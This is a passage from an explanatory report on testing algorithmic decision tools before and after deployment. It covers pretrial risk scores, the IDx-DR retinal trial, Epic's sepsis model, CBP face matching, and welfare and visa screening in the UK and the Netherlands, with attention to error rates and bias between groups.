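| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 27% (160 of 600) | 10% (80 of 800) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of future arrests. Yet a person in group A who would have stayed out of trouble is almost three times as likely to get a flag. This is the conflict that Chouldechova proved in 2017, and it follows from the base rates. With sensitivity *s*, base rate *b* and positive predictive value *v*:

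false positive rate = *s* × [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*]

If *s* and *v* are the same for both groups and *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no false positives. The developer could lower group A's rate to 10% by wrongly flagging only 60 of its members, but then 80% of group A's flags would be correct, compared with 60% of group B's.

Most studies of bias in the PSA have looked at calibration or overall accuracy. *Testing predictive biases*, which covers several sites, found that the tool predicted consistently for white, black and Hispanic men and women. In Kentucky, RTI found that black defendants received lower failure-to-appear scores than white defendants who missed court equally often. Researchers in Lucas County, Ohio, also compared error rates. They found that the PSA predicted new arrests equally well for black and white people, but false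 positives were more common among black people. ProPublica had reported the same pattern for COMPAS.

### Better than a judge's guess?

Supporters argue that courts should compare the tools with judges' unaided decisions, and that even a modest AUC is worth having if those decisions are less accurate. APPR cites a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl of 136 studies in education, psychology and criminal justice. On average, statistical formulas predicted outcomes more accurately than professionals relying on their own judgment. APPR also cites studies in which experienced professionals did no better than chance at predicting reoffending.

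This is a good argument for building such tools, but it can't justify using a particular score in a particular county. For example, an average over 136 studies doesn't show how accurate a score is for Native American defendants in Pennington County. The local validations also did not measure how well local judges would have predicted without the PSA, so they cannot show that the PSA predicted better than the judges did. Testing whether judges decide better once they see a score requires a trial.

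Critics object mainly to the data. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, its members accumulate more convictions, which raise their risk scores. They are also rearrested more often, which makes those scores look accurate. A validation study that uses arrests as its outcome cannot detect this. Predictions of missed court dates are less open to the objection because a court can see who is absent, although earlier convictions still raise the scores for missing court.

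Counting convictions from a shorter period may be a partial remedy. The PSA counts those from a person's whole life, and in 2023 DeMichele and colleagues tested periods of one to ten years on jail records from a large jurisdiction. According to APPR's summary, the new-arrest score stayed just as accurate, and the share of black people it rated as high risk fell.

NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments*, which reviews bias findings for many tools, reports that researchers who had concerns recommended adjustments and further testing but did not conclude that courts should drop the tool. Zottola and colleagues went further in Pennington County, at least for the failure-to-appear score.

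Others have declined to require a tool. When Ohio's Supreme Court revised its bail rule in July 2020, concerns about bias prevented support for a statewide requirement, according to the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission. The same concerns led the Pretrial Justice Institute, a national organisation, to withdraw its support for widespread adoption. Ohio's judges may still adopt a tool locally. The commission recommends that they do, but it endorses no particular tool and encourages each court to evaluate the options itself. Such an evaluation can be difficult even for a court with years of data. Lucas County had used the PSA since 2015, but when researchers revalidated it there in 2021, they could not reproduce the results of an earlier local study.

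## Testing a system in the conditions where it will be used

Retinal software depends on someone taking a clear photograph, and a face matcher at an airport gate depends on the gate agent using the camera. Tests on past records leave those steps out, but a prospective test can measure them.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx tested its retinal software, IDx-DR, in primary-care practices, where it would be used, before the FDA authorised it in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes between January and July 2017, none of whom had a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease or symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival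 product, AEYE-DS, in similar patients.

Each practice in the IDx-DR trial picked operators from its own staff. The operators had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye, and they received four hours of training before the study and none during it. The operator took two photographs of each eye, and the software either accepted them or prompted the operator to retake them. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs.

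Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, an independent laboratory, graded these photographs without knowing the software's results, and the majority's decision set the final grade.

IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff was one of the company's directors, so it mattered that IDx could not influence the result. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. Another contractor managed and audited the data, and nobody analysed the results part-way through.

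In the end, 819 patients had both a result from the software and a complete grading.

| | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software passed the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was therefore 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity 89.5% (556 of 621). The paper's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that adjusts specificity because, midway through the study, the researchers began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get more cases. Of the 500 patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the whole sample. At that lower rate, about 69% of the software's flags would be correct, instead of the 73% in the table.

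Another 40 patients had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the software was wrong about every one of them, sensitivity falls to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. That is very unlikely, but the calculation gives the lowest values that the missing data could have produced.

### Which hypothesis the trial tested

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The claim about specificity is well supported, since the 95% confidence interval began at 88.3%. The interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

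The trial could still succeed because its formal test used a lower threshold. Success required rejecting both the hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75% and the hypothesis that specificity was below 77.5%. The researchers used the 85% figure, the alternative hypothesis, to calculate how many patients they needed. With 149 diseased patients, a system whose true sensitivity was 85% would have had roughly an 85% chance of passing the sensitivity test.

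The trial passed that test easily. It would have passed even in the worst case for the missing gradings, where the interval ran from 76.7% to 84.2%, entirely below 85%. The results are strong evidence that the software finds more than three-quarters of cases, but they don't establish that it finds more than 85%. The software would have had to find about 180 of the 198 cases, seven more than it did, for the lower end of the interval to exceed 85%.

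The software did better on the patients who most needed a specialist. It flagged 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases, when judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the software's 87% is respectable.

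The trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight. It had no comparison group and did not follow patients after the examination. For the software to prevent blindness, a flagged patient has to see a specialist and get treatment in time. Abràmoff and colleagues rely on existing evidence that early detection works and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Their argument is reasonable, but the trial did not test it.

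The software also screens only for diabetic eye disease. It gave negative results to six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. If patients treat a negative result as a substitute for a full eye examination, these conditions could go unnoticed for longer.

### Why the laboratory figure was higher

An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in the clinics and gave three likely reasons.

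Part of the drop came from checking the software against better photographs. In the laboratory study, experts had graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed, so they could not record swelling that the photographs did not show, and the software was not penalised for missing it. The trial's reference photographs showed depth and covered more than twice as much of the retina. Even with these photographs, the reading centre identified swelling at the centre of the retina in only six of the 19 patients in whom a separate scan found it.

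Photograph quality also differed, because the software had to work with pictures taken by novices while the reading centre graded pictures taken by professionals. The practices enrolled patients as they came and tried to account for all of them, so the mix of cases was less likely to be unrepresentative than in a prepared dataset.

The trial cannot show how much each of these contributed. An approver with only the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss about 3 in every 100 cases, but it missed about 13 in every 100 in the clinics.

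### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treatment works better the sooner it starts. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had adequately evaluated it.

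In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, which they called substantially worse than the performance Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which patients developed sepsis. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

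Many of the correct alerts also added little, because doctors had already acted. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis (7%) were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic may have calculated its figures correctly despite the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that raises its score in response can look accurate without telling the doctor anything new.

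*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital would have had to run its own test to know where in that range its results would fall.

### The second version

Epic has since replaced the model, so the 2021 results apply only to the first version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the second version to November 2022. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Epic trained the second on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

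Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using data from just after each system switched the model on. To compare results across the four, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
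|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to find 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis, as a share of those tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic, the developer, had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, and this time outsiders found similar figures. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. But the best threshold varied so much between sites that Michigan could have missed many cases by using Emory's score of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients.

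The last row matters because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model found about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%, although no model could have given much warning for people who were already so ill.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. The 60% figure was calculated by counting the model as correct if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, sensitivity fell to between 25% and 44%. Over 12 hours, staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

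Testing a system after staff have begun to rely on it can also make the system look more accurate than it is. The study identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which then makes the alert look correct. The researchers found that recorded sepsis rates had stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small. A hospital can reduce it by running a new model for a few months with the scores hidden from staff before using it for alerts.

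By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first. The 2026 study did not examine whether either version reduces deaths.

### Face matching at the departure gate

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses face recognition to confirm that foreign visitors have left the country. Before a flight, its system collects passport, visa and border photographs of the people on the passenger list. A camera at the gate photographs each traveller, and the system looks for a match. Airlines and airports provide the cameras, and CBP officers are generally not present.

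CBP showed in its 2017 pilot at nine airports that it could match 98% of passengers, according to the DHS inspector general (DHS OIG, 2018). In May and June 2019, a CBP team independent of the programme tested the system more formally against CBP's own written requirements. The Government Accountability Office's *Facial Recognition Technology* reports the results.

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
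|---|---|---|
| Travellers correctly matched | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers matched to someone else's photograph | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Eligible travellers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

The matching rate covers only travellers whom the gates photographed. Of every 1,000 eligible travellers, the gates photographed about 800 and the system matched about 784. About 200 of the 216 failures were travellers the gates did not photograph, so a better matching algorithm could have prevented only about 16.

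A laboratory test of the algorithm would not have revealed the problems that arose in use. Cameras broke down, and staff had set some systems up wrongly. To speed up boarding, gate agents let families and people in wheelchairs board after checking their documents by eye. On one flight that GAO staff watched, poor lighting and camera problems kept the system from matching about a quarter of travellers.

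The test team recommended standards to ensure that cameras could photograph people of any height. CBP declined because it did not want to tell airlines what equipment to buy. It predicted that the rate would improve as staff and travellers got used to the system.

The Department of Homeland Security's director of testing then had to rate the whole programme. In December 2019 he found that it gave airport officers no clear, measurable benefit, which would normally have meant a rating of "not operationally effective". But it did make departure records more reliable, which could help the department find people who overstay. He created a new rating, "potential to be operationally effective", and the department approved full deployment the same month.

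GAO recommended that CBP develop a plan for reaching the 97% photo-capture target. CBP agreed but later dropped the target. GAO's recommendation-tracking page, *Facial Recognition* (2020), shows that the department approved new requirements with no photo-capture minimum in November 2022. CBP officials told GAO that airlines take part voluntarily and that CBP cannot staff every gate.

These are real constraints, and CBP had written the target when it thought it might run the cameras itself. But CBP could still have set a lower minimum that airlines could meet. Because it set none, the programme no longer has to meet any standard on the measure where it had performed worst.

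### Accuracy by sex and region

CBP's own analysis found that age, sex and nationality made a negligible difference to matching, but the agency had no data on travellers' race or ethnicity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, ran an independent test. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) used real border photographs to simulate 567 flights of 420 passengers each, and tested 29 algorithms on these simulated flights.

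The best algorithms identified more than 99.5% of passengers when there was one stored photograph of each. An algorithm submitted in 2018 by NEC, the company that supplied the US programme, identified 98.7%. Many algorithms failed to recognise women slightly more often than men, but the difference often amounted to one more missed passenger per flight, and it was smaller or absent in the more accurate algorithms.

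The differences were larger for false positives, where the system matches a traveller who is not on the flight to someone who is. Most algorithms made this error two or three times as often for women as for men. The rate was commonly ten times as high for Asian women as for European men. The worst algorithm made the error in only about 1 in 333 searches even for Asian women, and few people try to board a flight that isn't theirs. NEC's algorithm had much smaller gaps between groups than most.

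NIST's public summary states that demographic differences had little effect, but the only errors it breaks down by sex are failures to recognise a passenger. The summary fairly describes who gets delayed at the gate. An approver worried about impostors, or about the system recording the wrong person's departure, would also need the false positive figures.

Grother and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well CBP's system works, because they had no access to the algorithm in use and did not test the cameras. A plan to give NIST the operational algorithm and actual images fell through, partly because of the pandemic. Their simulation also starts from existing photographs, whereas airlines had sent very tall and very short travellers, and those with children, to the manual line. None of these comparisons counts it as an error when the agent never photographs a traveller, such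 as one in a wheelchair.

### The programme in 2026

CBP had face matching for departures at 27 airports in May 2020. By October 2026 the number was 66, according to *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (McConvey, 2026). CBP also uses face matching for arrivals at every US airport that receives international flights. In 2020 CBP told GAO that it regarded face matching on arrival as an upgrade of existing technology and did not intend to test it formally, so the formal testing that had exposed the problems at departure gates did not cover CBP's most widespread airport use.

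The population has also changed. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens* (2025), a regulation that took effect that December, lets the government photograph all noncitizens on entry and exit. US citizens can still opt out, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens*. Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit* reports that the regulation removed a 15-airport limit and the exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79. The 2019 requirements had covered only travellers aged 14 to 79. Grother and colleagues warn that many algorithms can produce 100 times as many false positives for elderly women from certain countries, which is a good reason to test the system again on the older travellers it now covers.

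CBP expects to cover arrivals and departures at all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years of the regulation. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) describes a plan to photograph members of Global Entry, a programme for pre-approved travellers, as they walk instead of asking them to pause for the camera. Movement can blur a photograph, and someone walking past may not face the camera. CBP would need a new test at those terminals to find out how many people it photographs well enough to match.

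## Comparing errors between groups in visa and fraud screening

A screening system can be equally accurate for two groups and still do more harm to one of them. Overall accuracy counts mistakes in a person's favour and mistakes against them equally, although only mistakes against them lead to a refused visa or a fraud investigation.

Amsterdam found such a gap in the first version of Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city shared its test results with journalists, who analysed them in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Some of the rates below come from that analysis, and the rest are calculated from those.

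| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that deserved investigation | 47% | 60% |
| Applications flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 58% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |

The model was about equally accurate for both groups. But among applications that gave no cause for investigation, it flagged 44% of those from non-Dutch applicants and 26% of those from Dutch applicants. Overall accuracy hides this gap because it also counts the cases the model missed, which made up a larger share of Dutch applications. A flag was slightly more likely to be correct for non-Dutch applicants, so whether the model looks fair depends on the measure, as it did with COMPAS.

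### How past refusals shape new scores

All these rates depend on officials' judgements about which applications deserved investigation. If a system influences those judgements and then learns from them, it creates a feedback loop.

Suppose an immigration office puts a nationality on a watch list if it refused more than 15% of that country's applicants the year before. Applicants from two countries are equally honest, but by chance the office refused 16% from one and 14% from the other. Officers now examine the first country's applicants closely and refuse 40% of them, while they check the second country's quickly and refuse 5%. A tester who compared the list with these refusals would conclude that it predicted them very well, even though the two groups were equally honest.

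This can happen even if the officers aren't prejudiced. Close checks find forged documents that quick checks miss, so some of the extra refusals may be justified. But the office never learns how many forgeries it missed among the second country's applicants.

An agency can weaken the feedback loop by using outcomes that its own officers do not decide, such as whether a visitor left on time. It can also check some randomly chosen cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

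### The visa streaming tool

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, introduced its "Streaming Tool" for visa applications in 2015. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, describes it as a database that added up scores for nationality, past immigration offences by similar applicants, and details such as age, occupation and travel history. The total determined whether each application was rated red, amber or green.

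The ministry also kept a secret list of nationalities that received a red rating automatically. The ministry could add a country to the list if that country's nationals had many "adverse events", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). These events included overstaying, illegal work and visa refusals, so the ministry's own refusals could keep a country on the list.

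The rating affected how officials handled an application. In Croydon, the ministry expected a trained official to decide 54 green visitor applications a day, but only 22.5 red ones. Officials needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, and also needed it to refuse a green one if no further checks or adverse information had come up.

In August 2019 officials told Bolt that they were granting 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africans and 55% of red ones. Bolt concluded that staff did not refuse red applications automatically, but was less sure that they considered every green application on its merits. A good risk tool would produce a large gap in grant rates, but so would a feedback loop. To tell which explained the gap, the ministry would have had to find out how many people with each rating broke the terms of their visas.

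An internal review in 2018 compared the ratings with officials' decisions. It found that officials had granted 65% of red-rated applications from India and 88% of amber-rated ones, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". The same figures could equally mean that the tool was flagging too many honest people.

The ministry's managers also reviewed samples of decisions, and its intelligence staff updated the risk data every quarter. A minister had authorised closer scrutiny of the listed nationalities, which equality law allows. None of this measured how often the tool gave a red rating to honest applicants from each country.

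Bolt recommended that the ministry explain the tool publicly and audit all three ratings. In its formal response, the Home Office (2020) accepted the recommendation but declined to release more about the method or data, arguing that applicants could exploit the information and that releasing it could damage relations with other countries. *Governance of AI*, evidence to Parliament from the legal charity Public Law Project, counters the first argument by saying that people cannot manipulate a system through traits they cannot change, such as nationality. That is a good reason to publish how much nationality counts, though perhaps not the details of every forgery check.

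### Withdrawal and replacement

In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and the digital rights group Foxglove took the ministry to court. They argued that the ratings influenced decisions as well as the level of scrutiny, which went beyond what the minister had authorised. They called the feedback loop irrational, because the tool could rate applicants as risky merely because it had given such ratings in the past, and said the ministry had failed to carry out a required data protection assessment.

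The ministry denied that the tool was discriminatory, but agreed to stop using it from 7 August 2020, before any hearing. It also promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection assessments for any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* calls this the first successful judicial review of a UK government algorithm, although no judge ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

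The first replacement did not use nationality. Staff checked each applicant against four criteria, such as recent travel and whether the trip would cost more than a tenth of their annual income. Applications that met at least three went to junior officials as "non-complex". In October 2021 the ministry brought back a list of nationalities that could face closer examination, with a new ministerial authorisation.

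In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Neal (2023) found that the system then in use appeared to comply with equality law. Every risk profile had an equality assessment, and those that inspectors sampled were generally very good. But ten of the 45 assessments were overdue for review, nine of them by 45 weeks on average. The ministry held no data on some of applicants' characteristics, including religion.

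One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit at a particular type of location. The ministry justified it by noting that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, but all matching applicants went into the complex queue. Of the applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officials decided about half of the complex ones within 15 working days, compared with 92% of the non-complex ones.

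The loop is now weaker, but part of it remains. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the profiles draw on asylum claims by people who received visas and on refusals for deception. Visa officials do not decide who later claims asylum, but they do decide whom to refuse for deception, and they are likely to find more deception where they check more closely. The profiles do not use data on overstaying because the ministry's departure records are too unreliable.

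### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration used a risk model to select childcare-benefit applications for manual checks. The model used citizenship as one indicator and gave applicants who were not Dutch citizens a higher risk score. Being selected could be costly because the administration often demanded back a family's entire benefit over a small error or a missing document, leaving some families owing tens of thousands of euros.

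In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because the administration did not need the information for that purpose. It reached the same conclusion about using nationality to look for organised fraud. The administration had also kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

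The authority could reach these findings without comparing error rates, because using nationality at all was unlawful. Someone could have found the problem by reading the list of inputs before launch. But removing nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, as Amsterdam discovered.

### Amsterdam's attempt to correct its model

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam wanted to use Smart Check to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias.

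Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or ethnic background. It flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56. An investigator could then ask for bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city compared groups by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

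The city then reweighted the past cases in the training data and retrained the model. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the model's association between non-Western nationality and risk.

On the old applications, the correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the flags' reliability differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before. Parents who cared for children full time had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too.

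The live pilot covered every application that arrived from June to August 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed from the old process. The City of Amsterdam had said in its public register entry that it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. In late November 2023 it ended the project because the model was not fair or effective enough.

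Investigations probably rose because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore greatly overestimated how common problems would be, and a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The correction may have fitted the old applications too closely, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Some of the gap could also be due to chance.

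The city's council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Many of the council's participants might have predicted trouble without statistics.

### Benefit advances in Britain

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found differences between groups in its own model and kept using it. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model flags requests with a high risk of fraud, and an official decides whether to pay.

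DWP was slow to publish evidence about the model. Public Law Project complained that the department was extending the model's use without having published an equality assessment. DWP later reported that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns, but it did not publish the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that a freedom of information request then revealed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias.

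DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group with how often officials refused to pay the people it flagged. DWP considers it a good sign if a group flagged more often also has a higher refusal rate, since the model may then be responding to real fraud.

The results for claimants under 35 fitted this pattern when DWP compared them with those aged 35 to 44. In other age groups, the model flagged people more often but was right less often. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials refused to pay the two groups equally often once the model had flagged them. (DWP's conclusion wrongly groups foreign nationals with those for whom the flags were less reliable.)

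Flags were therefore about equally reliable for both groups, but the model wrongly flagged a larger share of foreign nationals, which counts as unequal treatment under the measure Amsterdam chose.

Both measures also rely on officials' decisions, because DWP counts a flag as correct if an official refuses to pay. DWP has one better safeguard than the Home Office had. It mixes randomly chosen requests with the flagged ones and does not tell officials which are which, so a flag is less likely to influence the decision. With enough random cases, DWP could also estimate how common fraud is in each group, including among people the model does not flag. The published assessment uses the random cases to show that the model finds high-risk requests about three times as efficiently as random selection, but not to compare groups.

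DWP gave several reasons for continuing:

- An official reviews the evidence and makes every decision on a flagged request.
- A flag delays payment of a request that is later approved by a median of only one day.
- Checking everyone would burden far more honest claimants.
- The model has helped to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances.

The department said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Its reasons are stronger than simply claiming that the model works, and a day's delay is much less harmful than what a Dutch family faced. But the delay figure leaves out honest people officials wrongly refused, and someone waiting a day for an advance may have no money for food.

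In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model without further action. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the watchdog, partly through classified information that outsiders cannot examine, that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The IMA was also satisfied with DWP's wider safeguards. Excluding nationality rules out the Dutch administration's mistake but not Amsterdam's, since other facts about a person can stand in for nationality.

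### Planning the comparison before launch

An agency should choose the groups and the measures before it sees any results, or it can pick whichever comparison looks best. The choice should depend on the harm an error could cause. If a false flag leads to a home visit, the agency should compare how often the system flags innocent people in each group. If officials treat a flag as strong evidence, they also need to know whether flags are equally reliable across groups.

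Comparing broad groups can hide differences within them. DWP compared UK nationals with all foreign nationals as one group. Public Law Project reports that 39 people told one migrants' charity that DWP had suspended their Universal Credit, and 35 of them were Bulgarian. The charity's clients are not a random sample, and the suspensions may have been unrelated to the advances model. But a combined category could not reveal a problem that affected only Bulgarians.

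The agency also needs data on the groups. DWP had set a minimum response rate of 70%, and too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about most characteristics protected by equality law, so it could test only age. An agency can find a gap like this before launch and collect the missing data during a pilot.

Small pilots can miss large differences between groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12.5% of men and 15.25% of women, so that women are wrongly flagged 22% more often, a gap like the one in Amsterdam. A tester would need about 2,500 men and 2,500 women to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% standard. With 400 of each, the confidence interval around a measured gap of 22% would run from 14% fewer wrong flags for women to 73% more. For a nationality with few people in the pilot, the agency may need to run it for longer or test extra cases from that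 group.

Finally, someone has to decide in advance how large a gap would stop the launch. DWP calls a disparity "notable" if one group's rate is less than 0.80 or more than 1.25 times the comparison group's. A gap of 22% would fall just inside that range. Even a notable disparity does not oblige DWP to stop, since it can monitor or investigate the disparity instead. A stopping rule would have to include what happens next, for example that the model stays off until a test on new applicants shows a gap within the limit.

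### Were caseworkers any fairer?

Supporters of screening tools can fairly object that nobody held human caseworkers to these standards. A Home Office manager told Bolt that relying on officials' local knowledge could entrench poor practice and make decisions inconsistent, whereas a tool applies criteria that others can audit. Amsterdam's figures support part of this argument. Its caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, although they had been less likely to wrongly investigate people with a foreign nationality than people with only Dutch nationality.

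This is a good reason to test the caseworkers too, but not to exempt the model from testing. Amsterdam measured both and found that its first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the process it would replace. A single model also applies the same mistake to every applicant, while different caseworkers may make partly different mistakes.

During the pilot, Amsterdam could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same kinds of people in the same months, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. The city could have made this comparison if it had left a random share of applications with the caseworkers. Ending the pilot did not correct the caseworkers' bias against women.

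## Measuring what people decide when they use the system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) defended its fraud model partly by pointing out that an official makes every decision on a flagged request. Other institutions have relied on similar arguments. The Department of Homeland Security classed many of its AI uses as low-impact because they only supported a decision, and Wisconsin's highest court allowed COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

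None of these approvals relied on measuring how often people caught the system's mistakes. Michigan's staff had played some part in thousands of the fraud findings that the state later overturned, so their involvement did not prevent those errors.

People can also cancel the benefit of a good system by ignoring it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Studies of a tool's accuracy cannot measure these effects, because they compare its predictions with what defendants did and don't examine what judges decided.

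### The Dane County trial

Many courts have reported good results after adopting the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that scores people on their age and criminal record. APPR, which supports the tool, summarises a study of Yakima County, Washington, where the release rate rose from 53% to 73% with no significant change in public safety or court attendance. But most courts introduced the PSA together with other reforms, so these studies cannot isolate its effect. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change in release conditions came at a hearing held before staff had completed the PSA, so the scores cannot have influenced those decisions. It is possible, as the researchers suggested, that adopting the tool had changed the court's culture.

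Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a defendant's first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. Software released the PSA report if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd, according to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017). Case numbers are unrelated to the defendant, so the two groups should have differed only in whether the commissioner and the lawyers saw the report. The report contained the scores and a recommendation, which the commissioner could ignore.

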